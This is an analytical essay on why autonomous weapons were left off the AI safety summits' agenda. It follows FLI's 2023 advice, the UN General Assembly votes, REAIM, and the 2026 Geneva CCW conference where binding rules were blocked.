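Seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known opponents of autonomous weapons, asked the British government to leave them out of it. The institute's leaders, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, addressed *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) to Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. One of its six recommendations for the hosts begins "Exclude autonomous weapons systems from the agenda".

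The institute's reasons were that a treaty process was already emerging in other forums and that taking on too many issues could undermine progress on civilian AI safety. Its advice probably did not cause the omission, since the government had already announced its aims for the summit. But the advice shows that someone could want a treaty on autonomous weapons without wanting the AI summits to discuss them.

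### What the institute wanted instead

The institute hoped to achieve a lot in two days. In its draft declaration, governments would agree to meet every six months, require independent audits of potentially dangerous AI systems before release, and monitor large concentrations of computing power. A working group would design a new global agency for advanced AI.

It also proposed sessions on loss of control, misuse and harm that AI had already caused. Its examples of such harm were Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money back from welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Amnesty International also raised when the summit opened. The institute was therefore willing to discuss present harms, as long as they were civilian.

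Imane Bello led the institute's work on the later summits. In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, Bello (2025) urged France to preserve the Paris summit's "niche" as the place where all major governments, including China, discuss AI safety. Bello also suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one on governing general-purpose AI and one on its public benefits. After an almost completely automated cyberattack, Bello (2026) used *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* to propose a closed-door briefing for senior officials in New Delhi on how attackers had exploited advanced AI.

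Both documents mention weapons only as something a model might help people build. Bello did not ask either host for a session on military AI, and did not repeat the 2023 request to exclude autonomous weapons.

### Was a treaty really on the way?

The institute's first reason holds only if another forum could deal with military AI, and in September 2023 the evidence for that was mixed. At the end of 2021, UNA-UK had reported that a small group of states, including Britain, the United States, India and Russia, used the CCW's consensus rule to block progress toward regulation. The treaty's main meeting, a review conference held every five years, followed and also failed to agree on steps toward new law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states of holding the majority "hostage".

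But support was growing elsewhere. By the end of 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), more than 100 countries regarded a new treaty as necessary, urgent and achievable. Austria was about to take the issue to the General Assembly. The institute's word "emerging" was fair, though negotiations had not begun.

The campaigners' best answer is that the treaty under discussion would not cover targeting software such as Lavender. The institute asked Britain to exclude only autonomous weapons. Its first reason for doing so does not justify leaving out the rest of military AI, because no treaty on the rest was emerging anywhere.

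### Would weapons have crowded out AI safety?

The second reason depends on two plausible assumptions: a summit can cover only so many subjects, and discussing weapons would divide governments that might otherwise agree. The United States and China both supported the Bletchley Declaration partly because it required little of either, and they would have found it much harder to agree on a paragraph about autonomous weapons.

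But the agenda widened even though weapons were left out, as later hosts added other themes. Critics complained that France had pushed safety aside. The institute could reply that including weapons would have made this worse, but nobody can test that claim.

Campaigners can also use the reports about Claude in the Iran war to dispute the line between civilian and military AI. This objection was weaker in 2023, when the best-known military systems were specialized.

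### The argument about China

In August 2023, Darren Jones, a Labour member of Parliament, made a more diplomatic argument in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety*. He wrote that China ought to attend and that, if it did, "the military aspect will be off the agenda". He thought the subject would be too difficult because of tension between China and the United States and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy. If China did not attend, he expected some discussion of military AI but no conclusion.

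Jones was predicting what would happen, not recommending it. The article also blamed Britain for some of the deadlock at the UN. Its point about the arms industry helps the campaigners more than the government, because protecting its own manufacturers is a much weaker excuse for a host to avoid a subject than keeping a rival in the talks.

The prediction supports leaving weapons out only if China's presence was worth more than a discussion of military AI and Britain could not have had both. The first is a reasonable assumption for a summit on frontier AI, since China is one of the main developers, and the institute also wanted China there.

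The second reason is doubtful. In February 2023 China and the United States both endorsed the call to action that ended the first REAIM summit. The text was not binding, but their endorsement shows that both could take part in a meeting on military AI. China also signed the main statement in Paris, where France held its military talks alongside the main summit. Britain could have tried the same arrangement at Bletchley.

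The British government's published descriptions of the summit give neither the institute's reasons nor Jones's. The only reason France gave for limiting its statement to civil uses was precedent.

### What the General Assembly did

On November 1, 2023, as delegates gathered at Bletchley Park, diplomats in New York voted on Austria's resolution in the First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament before the full Assembly votes. The committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records that the full Assembly adopted it on December 22 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

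So another forum was acting on the day the summit opened. The resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the weapons, but it began only a consultation, not negotiations. Governments that opposed a treaty could support the resolution without conceding much, as Britain did.

CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger as voting against the resolution in the committee, while China, Israel and Turkey were among those abstaining. India hosted the fourth AI summit little more than two years later.

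The following year's committee vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. That resolution also set up talks in New York, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes as the first to include all states. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been very broad from the start and has hardly changed. Fewer governments have backed a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130.

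### The voluntary agreements

Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the Bletchley summit, announced on November 1 that about 30 countries had joined a US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise measures such as legal reviews of new weapons and oversight by senior officials. The declaration is broader than the proposed treaty because it covers military AI in general, but it is not legally binding.

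REAIM produced agreements of the same kind. The Hague summit in 2023 ended with a Call to Action and the Seoul summit in 2024 with a Blueprint for Action. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that neither document contained binding rules or even a recommendation for new legal safeguards. The organizers of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, wanted to move from principles to implementation, but the campaign expected no better result. Fewer than half of the attending countries endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not endorse it.

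Elizabeth Minor, the campaign's head of policy, argued in A Coruña that the military AI discussed at REAIM needed the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons. Minor added that battlefield technology often passes to police forces and border agencies, so civilians far from any war have an interest in the rules.

REAIM gave governments a place to discuss the targeting software that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. To that extent, the division of labor between the summits worked. But REAIM produced discussion and voluntary principles, not the legally binding rules the campaigners wanted.

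### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States might have begun negotiating that law in the CCW. In 2023 they had told a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and repeatedly revised a draft. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the draft ready for negotiation, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

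The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, so the review conference that November had to decide what to do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites press reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates talked informally to get around Russia's veto.

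In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates for a treaty, describes how the text changed. He writes that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed its main provisions, which usually signals disagreement. On Friday, somebody suggested a "framework protocol", which few people seemed to understand.

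At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a binding treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

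States agreed to develop an instrument by consensus, and the experts will report back in 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The wording still allows a binding protocol, but each state keeps its veto, so Russia or the United States can block one in 2028 as well.

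Russia opposed binding rules most openly. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted them. France, which had supported a binding protocol, called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Several of the countries that most wanted rules compromised in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

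### Where the campaigners want to go next

ABC News reported that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Van Rooijen said the delay put civilians at risk while armed forces were already using these weapons and using AI for targeting. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark called the result an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", presumably the UN General Assembly, though the statement does not name it.

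The institute had told Britain in 2023 that other forums were dealing with the problem. Tegmark now described one of them as shambolic. He also rejected the claim that international tensions are too high for new law, pointing out that countries have agreed to disarm during earlier periods of hostility. This answers the kind of argument Jones made. But Tegmark did not propose adding weapons to the AI summits' agenda, so he was not reversing the 2023 advice.

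In August, before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said it wanted the CCW to negotiate a protocol within a year, but it also described a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the members agree, they must hold a conference to negotiate it, open to all countries, including non-members. The campaign has also urged the General Assembly to order negotiations, calling the CCW "incapable of producing the legally binding instrument". In August the campaign said the choice of forum mattered less than getting started.

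The Article 8 route takes 65 members, and 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft. But some of them may have meant negotiations that included the major military powers, and might hesitate to go ahead without those powers.

Governments have negotiated outside the CCW before. They produced the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines that way after talks in the CCW fell short. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Those three might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Britain had this risk in mind when it insisted that any rules must bind the countries likely to build such weapons. Campaigners hope that a treaty would also put pressure on countries that refuse to sign.

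### Would the AI summits have done better?

The failure in Geneva weakens the case for leaving the subject to other forums, but it does not show that the AI summits could have succeeded. Bletchley brought together most of the treaty's powerful opponents and few of its leading supporters. All six of the countries that reportedly resisted binding rules alongside Russia had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but only Brazil and Ireland had done so among the seven that proposed negotiations.

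Opponents can veto a text on weapons in the CCW, but they could not have done so at the AI summits. A government that dislikes a summit statement can refuse to sign it while the others go ahead. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, and Russia did not endorse the Bletchley Declaration. The host has more power than any single guest because it sets the agenda and draws up the guest list. Of the four hosts, Britain and South Korea were reportedly among the countries that resisted binding rules in 2026, and India had voted against the first UN resolution. Only France had a record of supporting a treaty, and only its summit led to a declaration on weapons.

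Judging by that declaration, the other summits could probably have achieved, at best, a voluntary promise from countries that mostly agreed already, worded loosely enough to attract signatures. That would have been a poor substitute for the treaty campaigners wanted from Geneva.

The case for discussing targeting software at the summits is stronger, because technology companies that supply armed forces attend them. Those companies can change what they sell without waiting for a treaty, and Russia cannot veto their contracts.
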